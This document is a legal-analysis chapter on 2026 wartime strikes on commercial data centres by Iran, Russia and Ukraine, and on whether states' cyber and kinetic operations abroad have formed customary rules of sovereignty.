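Eight weeks after the blackout in Caracas, Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf. By October 2026, Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's data centres. All three governments publicly acknowledged attacks and gave reasons, so these cases involve much less guesswork than Caracas. They said either that the enemy's armed forces used the computers or that they were responding to something the enemy had done. In war, only military use can make a data centre a lawful target, and there is little public evidence of such use.

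### Iran's attack on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by what Amazon called "a drone strike in close proximity", according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there, but it isn't clear whether Iran aimed at it and missed or was attacking something else nearby.

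Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region keeps running if one zone fails. The UAE region had three zones and lost two. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists businesses that reported disruption, including three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing app Careem. The strikes caused structural damage, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the sites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, which quotes the statement, adds that most customers had recovered from backups or copies elsewhere.

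The United States and Israel may have attacked data centres too. According to Lawfare, at least two in Iran were reportedly bombed on 5 March. The digital rights group SMEX, citing civil society reports, says they were in Tehran and that one reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Iran's shifting explanation

In March, Iranian state television justified the strikes by citing the data centres' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". On 11 March, the semi-official news agency Tasnim published a list of dozens of sites in the region, labelled "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", which included Microsoft and Google data centres (The Intercept, 2026).

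By April, the Guards' stated reason was retaliation. On 2 April they announced that they had destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain in response to assassinations of Iranians. According to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026), they called this their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region, although their drones had hit Amazon a month earlier. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes their threat to punish the other companies they had named "much more severely" if the killings continued.

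On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed the same company's central infrastructure in Bahrain. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that this time they were retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. In another statement, quoted by NDTV, the Guards again cited the centre's military use, saying it "plays a major role in completing information for the American child-killing army".

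Taken literally, these announcements mean that Iran destroyed Amazon's Bahrain operation in April and at least once more in July. SMEX reports further damage there in March and April. But Euronews (2026) had no response from Bahrain, the United States or Amazon to the claim of 21 July, and Amazon's public status page did not confirm a strike. A boast that nobody can confirm shows only what Iran wanted others to think it had done. The six-step scale was not designed for such boasts, because it is based on the assumption that governments admit too little.

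Iran also made threats that it did not carry out. About a month after the first strikes, it named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets, alongside defence contractors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. It then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE, part of an AI computing campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. By October the project was reportedly under review. That month, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

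### Russia's "digital detox"

Russia began an intensive campaign against Ukrainian data centres on 23 September 2026. The first strikes cut or disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Over the next two days, Russian forces destroyed a data centre that held equipment belonging to the hosting company MiroHost and damaged others. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) lists the companies hit, mostly ordinary hosting firms and internet providers. Several kept working from backup sites, but a strike on Cosmonova interrupted broadcasts by several television channels.

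The Russian Defence Ministry explained the strikes on 26 September by saying that the data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". The next day it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported.

The strikes continued through October. On the 19th, a ballistic missile damaged a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a count by Russian state media, lists five sites that the ministry reported hitting that month, including one belonging to the bank Ukrsibbank that it reported hitting twice.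 The ministry named the companies each time.

### Ukraine's response

Ukraine hit a Yandex data centre on 8 October, in the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). Yandex is a technology company whose services in Russia include web search, taxis and email. Three more strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, followed within a week.

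| Date in October 2026 | Site | AI computing | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Two supercomputers for training AI models, Lyapunov and Chervonenkis | Complete shutdown |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | None of Yandex's three supercomputers | Part of the site disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Yandex's third supercomputer, Galushkin | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | AI hub under construction | Damage not disclosed |

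Four days after the Sberbank strike, Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in St Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte.

The disruption spread well beyond Yandex. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company's cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and that those affected included retailers, internet providers and a psychotherapy service. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026) adds that commercial courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Yandex has not disclosed whether the drones damaged its supercomputers. If they did, Western export restrictions will make the Nvidia chips inside hard to replace.

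The Yandex data centre that Ukraine hit at Sasovo stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that is under Western sanctions and helps to supply defence companies. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) left unclear whether the data centre or the plant was the target. President Volodymyr Zelensky largely settled the question the same day. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and "we responded". He did not claim that the Russian military used Yandex's computers.

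### When a data centre is a military target

Under the law of armed conflict, only military objectives are lawful targets, and all other objects are civilian. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains the two-part test for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

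Under the first part of the test, a data centre is judged by its present or planned use. A centre that processes intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI passes easily. One that only stores personnel records for American park rangers fails. The building itself has to serve the military, so a company's military contracts are not enough. Under the second part, the attacker's advantage can be small but not speculative. Destroying a building whose military data is also stored in three other places still gives the attacker a small advantage.

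A data centre's past use does not make it a lawful target. Anthropic built its Claude models partly with an Amazon data centre in Indiana, and American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that this history would not make the Indiana site a target, but that the site could become one if it were currently training a model for use in military operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects.

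Iran's claim of military use was plausible in general but weak for these buildings. Amazon is one of four companies that supply the Pentagon with cloud computing. However, American rules require such companies to keep government data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises an exception, and no exception for the Gulf is publicly known. An Air Force contractor told reporters that "contractor and non-operational data" might have been affected, which falls well short of war planning. Iran's best argument is that militaries prefer to run time-sensitive AI close to the fighting. The Emirati or Bahraini armed forces may also have used the centres, which would have counted as military use once Iran was at war with those countries.

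An attacker must settle such doubts before it strikes, and the prevailing view is that an object counts as civilian if doubt remains. According to Just Security, state television said that the Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's war effort. If that wording is accurate, the explanation is damaging, because an attacker may not bomb a building to find out what it is used for. The Intercept paraphrases the aim as highlighting that role, which would be less damaging because it implies that the Guards already believed they knew what the role was.

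Lawyers disagree about how much to conclude from this. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks "likely war crimes", but finds too little information to say the same of the American and Israeli strikes on Tehran. Klonowska and Schmitt give no verdict, but hold that Iran's strikes were unlawful if the centres had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one. Their caution seems right for a criminal accusation, which would have to be proved. It is fairer to judge Iran's public justification by what Iran has offered to rebut the presumption that the buildings were civilian, which appears to be very little.

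Russia's claim that the data centres process intelligence fits the test better than anything Ukraine has said about Yandex. A site that does this is probably a military objective, but a general statement about data centres cannot establish that each of them does, and a bank's computers need more explanation than most. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cyber security, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications. This is limited evidence, because he speaks for one side and a well-run army would have backups. The ministry's joke about a "mandatory" detox is more telling, because it sounds like a punishment for people who use the internet. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that the campaign was meant to hurt the economy and disrupt digital services for civilians and businesses.

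### Two kinds of data in one building

Commercial data centres often serve both armies and ordinary customers. On the dominant legal view, if part of such a building qualifies as a military objective, the whole building does. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. States and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts as part of that harm.

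The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts of a data centre that the military also uses, at least if it is impossible to hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. On their view, a bank's servers could lose their protection because of a single rack of military servers in the next aisle. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position many others share, holds that the attacker must count damage to the civilian parts and consider less harmful methods. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that this could mean using a cyber operation, where feasible, to block the military's access to its data instead of bombing the building.

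The American view would help Iran, because under it Iran would not have had to count the loss of Emirati banks' servers when deciding whether to attack Amazon's building. The United States would find it awkward to complain about that loss without abandoning its view, but it could still argue that the building had no military use.

Even on the Red Cross's view, much of what customers experienced would carry little weight. Being unable to order food or check a bank balance is an inconvenience, which counts under the rules only if it leads to something worse, such as hunger or a failure of medical care. The data that Amazon could not restore is a harder case, because lawyers have not agreed on whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage. If it isn't, the calculation includes the broken machines but not the permanent loss of a company's records.

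An attacker also has trouble finding out what a data centre contains. Cloud systems move work around and hide it from outsiders, and sometimes even the provider does not know what a customer is running. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) argues that ignoring military use because civilians share the building would overlook a real contribution to the war, but that treating every shared building as military would abolish the presumption that favours civilians. Buzatu wants armed forces to keep their systems apart from civilian ones, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre. The law already requires states to take feasible steps of this kind, so an army that hides its AI on servers holding hospital records may be breaking the law before anyone attacks.

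### Retaliation as a reason

An attack by the other side does not make the target of a retaliatory strike a military objective. Whether a building at Sasovo was a military objective depends on its use, and Russian missile strikes on Kyiv do not change that. Likewise, Iran's appeals to assassinations and to the strikes on Darkhovin do not establish that its own targets were military objectives.

International law once allowed reprisals more widely. These are otherwise unlawful attacks meant to force an enemy to stop its own violations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Iran is not a party, and customary law is less settled on whether such reprisals are forbidden. The strikes cannot be justified as countermeasures either, because countermeasures may not involve force.

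Ukraine might be able to make a better case for these strikes than it has. Russia's military may use Yandex's cloud, and the supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir could in principle train military models. The Sberbank site is harder to justify as a target because it was unfinished and presumably processed very little. Only its "purpose", meaning its planned future use, could have made it a military objective. Zelensky also suggested that the attacks had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, which others soon disputed. Even if he was right, a reduction in bot activity is not obviously a military advantage.

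Zelensky's phrase "in kind" can be read in two ways. Ukraine may believe that Russia broke the law and that this entitled Ukraine to do the same in response, in which case the rule protecting civilian data centres survives. Or it may believe that Russia's conduct has made data centres ordinary targets for both sides, which would weaken the rule. Zelensky said he could not give all the details, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026), and it is unclear from his published words which he meant.

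The claims of military use are more useful as evidence of custom. A government that defends bombing a data centre by saying the enemy's army used it accepts, at least in public, that it needed such a reason. By the reasoning of *Nicaragua*, such a defence tends to support the protection of civilian sites even if the claim is false. But none of the three governments' quoted statements cites a rule of law, so the strikes stay on step five of the scale. Tehran comes closest to a legal claim with its position, as NDTV describes it, that any facility or base in the Middle East that American forces use for strikes on Iran is a "legitimate target".

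### The missing argument about territory

That position does not address the host state. Russia and Ukraine bombed each other, so the state hosting each data centre was also the enemy. The UAE and Bahrain were not among the countries that attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran therefore had to answer two separate objections: that a data centre is a civilian building, and that Iran had no right to use force in the Emirates at all.

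Passing the military-objective test answers only the first question. Klonowska and Schmitt note that Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, so the law of armed conflict applied. But that law applies equally to aggressors and victims, and it does not make the bombardment lawful. They and Buzatu both set aside whether Iran could lawfully strike those countries. To justify the strikes, Iran would have to show that it was defending itself against the two states, or that they bore some responsibility for the American attacks. The presence of an American company's servers would hardly be enough to show either.

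An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until the company cut off its access in 2025. If military use alone gave an attacker the right to strike a data centre in any country, Israel's enemies would have had the right to bomb those servers. Ukraine keeps important data in allied European countries, which has limited the damage from Russia's strikes. Russia's stated reason would cover any of those servers that held Ukrainian intelligence, yet every data centre on its October list was in Ukraine. This may reflect respect for other states' territory, but fear of a war with NATO would explain it just as well.

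How much a host's protest adds to the law also depends on whether the host objects to the attack on its territory or to the choice of target. If the UAE objected only to the bombing of its territory, its complaint would apply equally to an airport or a warehouse. Such a protest would be strong evidence that a state may not bomb a neighbour to reach its enemy's computers, but no evidence that data centres have special protection. Other states would learn more from an objection that the target was civilian, because it would apply even between countries already at war.

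Some official reactions contained neither objection. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that "all infrastructure is at risk" until the war ends. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, called the attack on Yandex "unprecedented", although Russia had been doing much the same to Ukrainian companies for two weeks. Both talked about protection. Neither country can now insist that a commercial data centre is a civilian building without inviting questions about those it has bombed, so their failure to object means little. Bahrain's lack of an immediate answer to Iran's July announcements means even less, since it may not have been clear that anything had been hit.

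### A poor precedent for AI

These strikes were carried out with drones and missiles during wars. A state that cited them as precedents for disabling a server in peacetime would be comparing itself to a state at war, and would first have to explain why it was entitled to use force.

None of the three governments said it was trying to stop a dangerous AI system, or even to slow a rival's AI research, which is the aim of some strategists who propose sabotage as deterrence between AI powers. Sasovo and Vladimir held AI supercomputers, but Ukraine also attacked Kaluga, which held none. Amazon's Gulf centres provided general cloud services, and there is no public confirmation that any army ran AI on them. Iran came closest to singling out a site for its importance to AI when it threatened Stargate, but it did not carry out the threat.

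The effect on AI was a by-product, and sources disagree about its size. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations agreed that they would hurt Russian AI but expected little effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind the United States and China.

The wartime test would also be poorly suited to dangerous AI systems, because it depends on whether a building serves the enemy's military operations, not on whether the software inside could harm the world. A data centre used to train a hazardous model for civilian customers would count as a civilian object, while one running a harmless program that schedules an army's fuel deliveries could become a target.

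## What the cases have in common and whether they form a rule

The table sets the operations side by side. Japan is missing because its new powers have not yet led to a publicly known operation.

| Case | Act | Place of the target | Step | Legal claim | Host's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Damage to centrifuges | Iran | 2–3 | None | Alleged illegality from 2012, but never formally called it force |
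| Glowing Symphony, 2016 | Deletion of files, seizure of accounts | Five or six countries, some of them allies | 5 | None that covers the hosts | No public protest; Germany reportedly unhappy |
| Internet Research Agency, 2018 | Loss of internet access for a few days | Russia | 3, later 4 and 5 | None | No formal protest known |
| Retadup and Emotet, 2019–21 | Removal of malware by police | Computers in many countries | 5 | Domestic law only | No protest known |
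| TrickBot, 2020 | False settings sent to infected machines | Computers in many countries | 2 | None | No protest known |
| PlugX, 2024 | Removal of malware by police | Countries that opted in | 5 | No rule named, but the hosts agreed | Took part |
| British operations, 2018–26 | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | 4–5 | General promise to obey the law | Nothing specific to answer |
| Caracas, 2026 | Power cut during a raid; hacking unproven | Venezuela | 4 | Self-defence and law enforcement for the raid, nothing for the blackout | Protest about wrecked substations |
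| Iran's strikes on Amazon, 2026 | Drone attacks on data centres | United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | 5 | No rule named; military use, then retaliation | No immediate answer from Bahrain to the July claim |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2026 | Missile and drone attacks on data centres | Each other's territory | 5 | No rule named; military use (Russia), reply in kind (Ukraine) | Further strikes |

No acting state in the table named a rule of international law that entitled it to disable the machines it attacked, so no case reaches step six.

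How much a government admitted depended mainly on the method it used. Missiles leave visible wreckage, and police have to explain their actions to judges and like to publicise successes. Governments that used military or intelligence hackers usually said nothing until journalists exposed the operation. The United States later became more open about two of its operations, but only once it could present them as successes.

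Host states protested mainly about damage they could show. Iran complained much faster about the explosion at Natanz than about Stuxnet, and Venezuela condemned the attack on its substations without mentioning hackers. No host state is known to have protested publicly against a remote deletion that broke nothing.

States were more careful in friendly countries than in hostile ones. The United States notified about 15 governments of Glowing Symphony, and the French let each country decide whether to clean up PlugX. Nobody is known to have asked Russia or Iran for anything. Two cases do not fit this pattern. French gendarmes removed Retadup from computers across Latin America without any known agreement, and Iran bombed data centres in two countries that had not attacked it.

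These ten entries do not amount to one practice, because the International Law Commission requires comparable instances and these range from missile strikes to uninstall commands. The strikes on data centres and the raid on Caracas were uses of force, which the UN Charter already prohibits with few exceptions, so they could only affect the scope of those exceptions. Stuxnet is the only case in which code alone probably destroyed machinery, and no state has admitted to it. A new rule might be forming in the two small groups that remain: military operations that delete data or cut connections, and police clean-ups of infected computers. The states known or reported to have carried these out are the United States, Britain, France, Germany and a few partners. The practice is neither widespread nor representative, so it could create a rule only if other states' reactions amounted to acceptance.

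### Why acting states stay silent

A secret way into a network stops working once the network's owner finds it. The Pentagon gave this reason for not telling allies about Glowing Symphony, and it probably explains why Cyber Command never acknowledged the TrickBot operation. But a government can keep its method secret and still give its legal justification. Trump could have called the 2018 outage a countermeasure without revealing how the United States cut the connection.

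Silence also makes escalation less likely. A government that suffers an unacknowledged attack can call it a fault or play down the damage, as Iran did in 2010. If the attacker announces the attack and claims a right to carry it out, the victim has to answer or appear to give in. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's top lawyer in 2020, warned his colleagues that a targeted state might consider an operation a use of force even if they did not. A public legal argument would expose that disagreement while the victim is deciding how to respond.

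Allies also benefit from silence. If Washington had named the countries where it deleted Islamic State files, each government would have had to tell its voters whether it had agreed, and then either share responsibility for an American military operation or protest against it. Keeping the list secret let these governments avoid that choice, but it also hid whether any of them had consented, which is what a lawyer most needs to know to judge what the operation shows about the law.

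Of these motives, only the fear of setting a precedent concerns the law itself. A state that claims a right to disable foreign servers gives its enemies grounds to claim the same right. This is the glass house dilemma again, and it is most acute for the countries with the best hackers, which also tend to have the most to lose. This fear is easily mistaken for doubt about whether an operation was lawful, but a government may think its operation lawful and still not want a rival such as Russia to use the same argument.

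An acting state could have any of the four motives whether or not it believed the operation was lawful, so its silence does not reveal what its lawyers thought.

### Eleven incidents and a rule book

The most systematic earlier study of this problem, Efrony and Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), found a similar reluctance to talk about law. Efrony and Shany asked whether states accept the rules in the *Tallinn Manual*, whose second edition (2017) also covers peacetime operations. They examined what the states involved did and said in eleven cyber operations that took place after the first edition appeared in 2013. They took their legal test from the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, including the one on failure to react.

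Their main findings were that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, that states showed uneven interest in making the law on cyber operations more certain, and that the growing need for a coordinated response to attacks might lead states to view the rules more favourably.

The American response to a campaign of attacks on its banks is an example of this reluctance. In March 2016 the United States brought criminal charges against seven Iranians over the attacks, and said that they worked for companies sponsored by the Revolutionary Guards. The attorney general promised not to let anyone "sabotage American financial institutions", and a prosecutor said that these were "no ordinary crimes". But in the remarks that Efrony and Shany quote, no official accused Iran of breaking international law.

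The study has limits as evidence about disruptive operations. It covers only eleven incidents, and incidents famous enough to study are not a fair sample of all incidents. Efrony and Shany were also testing one set of rules, the *Tallinn Manual*. A government might ignore the manual because it dislikes having professors write its law, but still believe that international law forbids the conduct in question.

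Their third finding has turned out half right. Governments have published many more legal positions since 2018, some of them jointly, but they still say very little about the law when they carry out operations, as most of the later rows of the table show.

### What governments say about sovereignty

The main disagreement is about whether a remote operation breaks international law when it involves neither force nor coercion. *Mapping the Position*, a study of official statements, counts 27 states that have individually set out a view on sovereignty in cyberspace and 55 that have done so jointly through the African Union. That leaves more than 100 of the UN's 193 members without a stated position.

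The published views fall into three groups.

| View | Who holds it | When an intrusion is unlawful | Deleting a militant group's files from a rented server abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate rule of sovereignty | Britain; the Pentagon's lawyers came close in 2020 | Only if it is force or coercive intervention | Lawful |
| A rule with a threshold of harm | Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, the Czech Republic, New Zealand | When it has sufficiently harmful effects in the host state | Disputed |
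| A rule without a threshold | France, Iran, Switzerland, the African Union | As soon as a state enters without permission | Unlawful unless the host agrees or an excuse applies |

Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls the second view "relative" sovereignty and the third "pure" sovereignty. Before the African Union stated its position, most states that had taken one held the relative view, and only three held the pure view. The article places the United States in the relative group.

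The American position has changed several times, so it is poor evidence that the law was ever clear. In 1999 a Pentagon legal assessment, quoted by Efrony and Shany, predicted that states might come to see an unauthorised electronic intrusion as "a violation of the victim's sovereignty" and even as equivalent to physical trespass. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2017 departed from that approach, and Ney said in 2020 that his office's view resembled Britain's. A year later the United States gave the UN a statement that legal scholars place in the middle group.

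The middle group agrees that there is a threshold but not on where it lies. The *Tallinn Manual* records the same disagreement among its experts. Most of them accepted that physical damage or a permanent loss of function violates sovereignty, but they split on whether deleting data or causing a temporary loss of function is enough. Glowing Symphony deleted data, and the 2018 operation caused a temporary loss of function, so both fall in the area where the experts disagreed.

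Germany's case shows that the threshold could permit both a state's own operations and ones it resents. Germany published its position in March 2021, and a month later its federal police had Emotet delete itself from computers around the world. A rule that ignores trivial effects would help justify that operation, although Germany is not known to have cited it. But the same rule might have allowed the United States' 2016 deletion of propaganda from a server in Germany, which the Germans reportedly resented.

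Of the governments that have published positions, New Zealand has come closest to claiming a right to disrupt, though it is not known to have carried out such an operation. Its 2020 statement accepts that territorial sovereignty is a rule but holds that the rule does not prohibit "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. New Zealand updated the statement in June 2025. Its foreign ministry's notice, *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), lists collective countermeasures, due diligence and humanitarian law as the main areas of change. Sovereignty is not among them, so New Zealand probably saw no reason to drop its earlier view.

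Thailand and South Korea published positions at about the same time. The 27 members of the European Union adopted a joint declaration on international law in cyberspace in November 2024, and 17 NATO allies had issued their own positions by early 2026, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Most of the new statements come from states that the table rarely or never lists as having acted, and the statements discuss rules without mentioning operations.

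The United Nations now has a permanent forum for such statements. Governments discussed the subject in a series of temporary groups until 2025. The Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security (ICTs are information and communication technologies) replaced those groups in 2026. *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (Wang, 2026) described it as the UN's first permanent body of this kind. One delegation said, in a United Nations transcript, that earlier groups had settled that international law applies, and that the remaining task was to work out "how exactly".

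The Mechanism held its first plenary meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026. China used the meeting to promote a new principle of "digital sovereignty", as its foreign ministry announced in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) begins with a complaint that the taboo on cyber warfare "has been openly broken". The complaint is more political than legal, since states can break a taboo without breaking a legal rule. The Mechanism cannot make law, but what governments say there about the law can count as *opinio juris*. The Mechanism would also be an obvious place for a host state to object to a particular operation.

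### The argument that nothing forbids these operations

Ney made the most authoritative case for this view in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, the published text of a March 2020 speech. He considered operations on foreign territory that lack the host's consent but involve neither force nor coercive intervention. A customary ban on them, he argued, would require widespread and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and he found too little of it. He cited many states' "public silence in the face of countless publicly known cyber intrusions". If states believed all such intrusions were illegal, they would presumably have said so.

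Like Corn and Taylor, he compared these operations with spying. Spying often uses the same techniques, and he thought international law does not prohibit it as such. Pentagon lawyers may therefore ask how closely a planned operation resembles intelligence work.

On its own, Ney's argument shows only that nobody has proved a ban. To conclude that states may act, he also needs a presumption that they are free to do whatever international law does not prohibit, which Corn and Taylor had drawn from the *Lotus* judgment in 2017. They also answered the objection that entering another country's systems violates its territory, arguing that the inviolability of borders protects only against harm far more serious than tampering with a terrorist's account. Corn probably influenced the official position directly, since Ney thanked him for helping to prepare the speech.

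Ney said that his office had applied this view in its legal reviews "to date". Those reviews presumably included the 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency, so the Pentagon's lawyers may well have thought that cutting off the agency broke no rule. Four months after the speech, Trump confirmed the operation without naming a rule. His statement and Ney's together supplied almost everything that step six requires, but Ney had not mentioned any specific operation. Other governments could guess at the connection, but no American official had asked them to accept it.

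The table gives this argument some support. Governments have disrupted computers abroad, several have admitted it, and hosts have rarely complained when nothing broke. The police clean-ups are the strongest support, because the police announced them.

But the silence Ney cites is less persuasive because some hosts in the table probably did not know about the intrusion, and others had little reason to defend a criminal's malware. Even when an intrusion is "publicly known", the host may not know who was behind it and so may have no one to protest to. Venezuela and Iran did protest about sabotage.

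Ney's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he rejected only a prohibition against *all* such operations. Germany, the Netherlands and Canada would agree, while holding that operations with more serious effects are unlawful. A lawyer who used the speech to defend destroying a foreign server would be going beyond what Ney said.

The comparison with spying is even weaker. Ney inferred that no custom prohibits espionage because states do it often, but the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that the principle of non-intervention is customary law even though states often violate it. Ney also presented the "defend forward" strategy as recognition of the legal view, but a policy statement adds little evidence for that view.

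The argument is also dated. In 2020 it was fair to say that most states had not expressed a view, but more than fifty African states have since jointly declared such intrusions unlawful.

### The argument that an existing rule forbids them

Opponents start from the rule that states must respect one another's territory, which is much older than the internet. They argue that this rule already covers remote operations, so nobody needs to prove a special ban on hacking, and anyone who claims an exception must prove it. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, supports this with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which applied the existing law of armed conflict to weapons invented after most of that law had taken shape.

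Terry was writing about spying, but his reasoning applies with more force to disruption, since if copying a file from a foreign server is unlawful, deleting it almost certainly is too. He argues that the general rule has never required damage. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in early 2023, American officials called it a violation of sovereignty and international law without alleging any harm. Police who investigate a crime in another country without permission also break the law, even if they damage nothing.

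Terry's balloon example does not help him much against Corn and Taylor, who accept that states have agreed on an especially strict rule for airspace. His police example is better because it concerns ordinary activity on the ground and shows that a state can violate international law by doing another state's official work, however gently. Terry adds that reading someone's private data is official work, since a country's own authorities often need a court order for it. The FBI's warrants to delete malware from American computers support treating deletion as official work too.

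Some governments have adopted this position. In 2019 France told the UN that "any unauthorised penetration" of another state's systems violates sovereignty, as quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database of official positions. Iran has said something similar. Britain denies that a rule exists, but Terry writes that this view has found little support and lists France, Germany and Canada among the states that rejected it. NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations treated sovereignty as a rule, so Britain had to add a reservation.

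The African Union's statement is the most detailed. Its Peace and Security Council issued it on 29 January 2024, and the Cyber Law Toolkit reproduces it in *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. The Council declared "any unauthorized access" by a state to computer systems in another state unlawful and rejected any minimum level of harm. It also said that a state may not enforce the law on foreign territory in response to cyber attacks from there, even if the enforcement has no harmful effects. This prohibition would apply to police who remove malware from a server abroad, and also to what Japan's new law allows. The Council added that an operation in one country may violate the sovereignty of a third country if it disrupts systems there.

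According to the statement, only technically advanced states could make much use of a right to enter foreign computers, so in practice the right would belong to "the most powerful States", a phrase taken from the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. Opinio Juris finds the position unsurprising because nearly all African states are more likely to be targets than attackers. This self-interest does not weaken the position as evidence of custom, because custom does not require states to be disinterested, and Britain's and America's views suit their own interests equally well.

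The African Union reports that its Assembly, in which all member states sit, endorsed the text, so it represents the views of the whole membership and not only the 15 states on the Peace and Security Council. The United States might still discount it as a joint statement, because it resists giving international organisations a role in making customary law. That objection would be weak, since the members' own governments approved the text.

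The statement is less absolute than its central sentence suggests, because it reserves the Union's position on countermeasures and on the limits of necessity. An intrusion that it calls unlawful might therefore still have an excuse. The statement also says that a host state that knows, or should know, that someone is using computers on its territory to commit an internationally wrongful act must take the feasible steps within its capacity to stop it. A state under attack could thus inform the host state and demand action instead of entering the server itself.

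Much of the table fits the view that a rule exists and states are breaking it. Governments that do not want to defend their conduct would be expected to deny it, refuse to comment or only hint at it. Terry cites Efrony and Shany's observation that no state accused of violating another's sovereignty had claimed a right to do so. Under *Nicaragua*, a prohibition survives breaches that nobody defends as lawful.

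The police operations are hard to reconcile with the strict view. France published its own strict view in 2019, and in July of that year its gendarmes began removing Retadup from computers abroad. French lawyers could reply that the gendarmes did not penetrate those computers, because the computers had contacted them. That may explain why France saw no conflict, but the African text might still cover the operation, and no African government is known to have complained about the similar operation against Emotet. Either states do not consider such operations violations, or they do not think the violations are worth a protest.

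Terry's count of supporters also needs some caution. He adds China and Russia because both rejected the Budapest Convention over its rule on police access to data abroad. They objected on grounds of sovereignty, so the inference is reasonable, but a government's reason for staying out of a treaty is weaker evidence than a statement about customary law. Terry also notes that both states run massive spying operations, and he lists five states, including Germany and the Netherlands, that want a threshold of harm. Many states therefore support some rule of sovereignty, but support for a rule without a threshold rests heavily on one regional statement.

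### The argument that the record settles neither

On a more cautious reading, these cases prove neither a permission nor a ban. States made no legal claim for the operations that other states could identify, and their statements about the law did not accompany any operation. *Nicaragua* rules out guessing at the missing legal claims.

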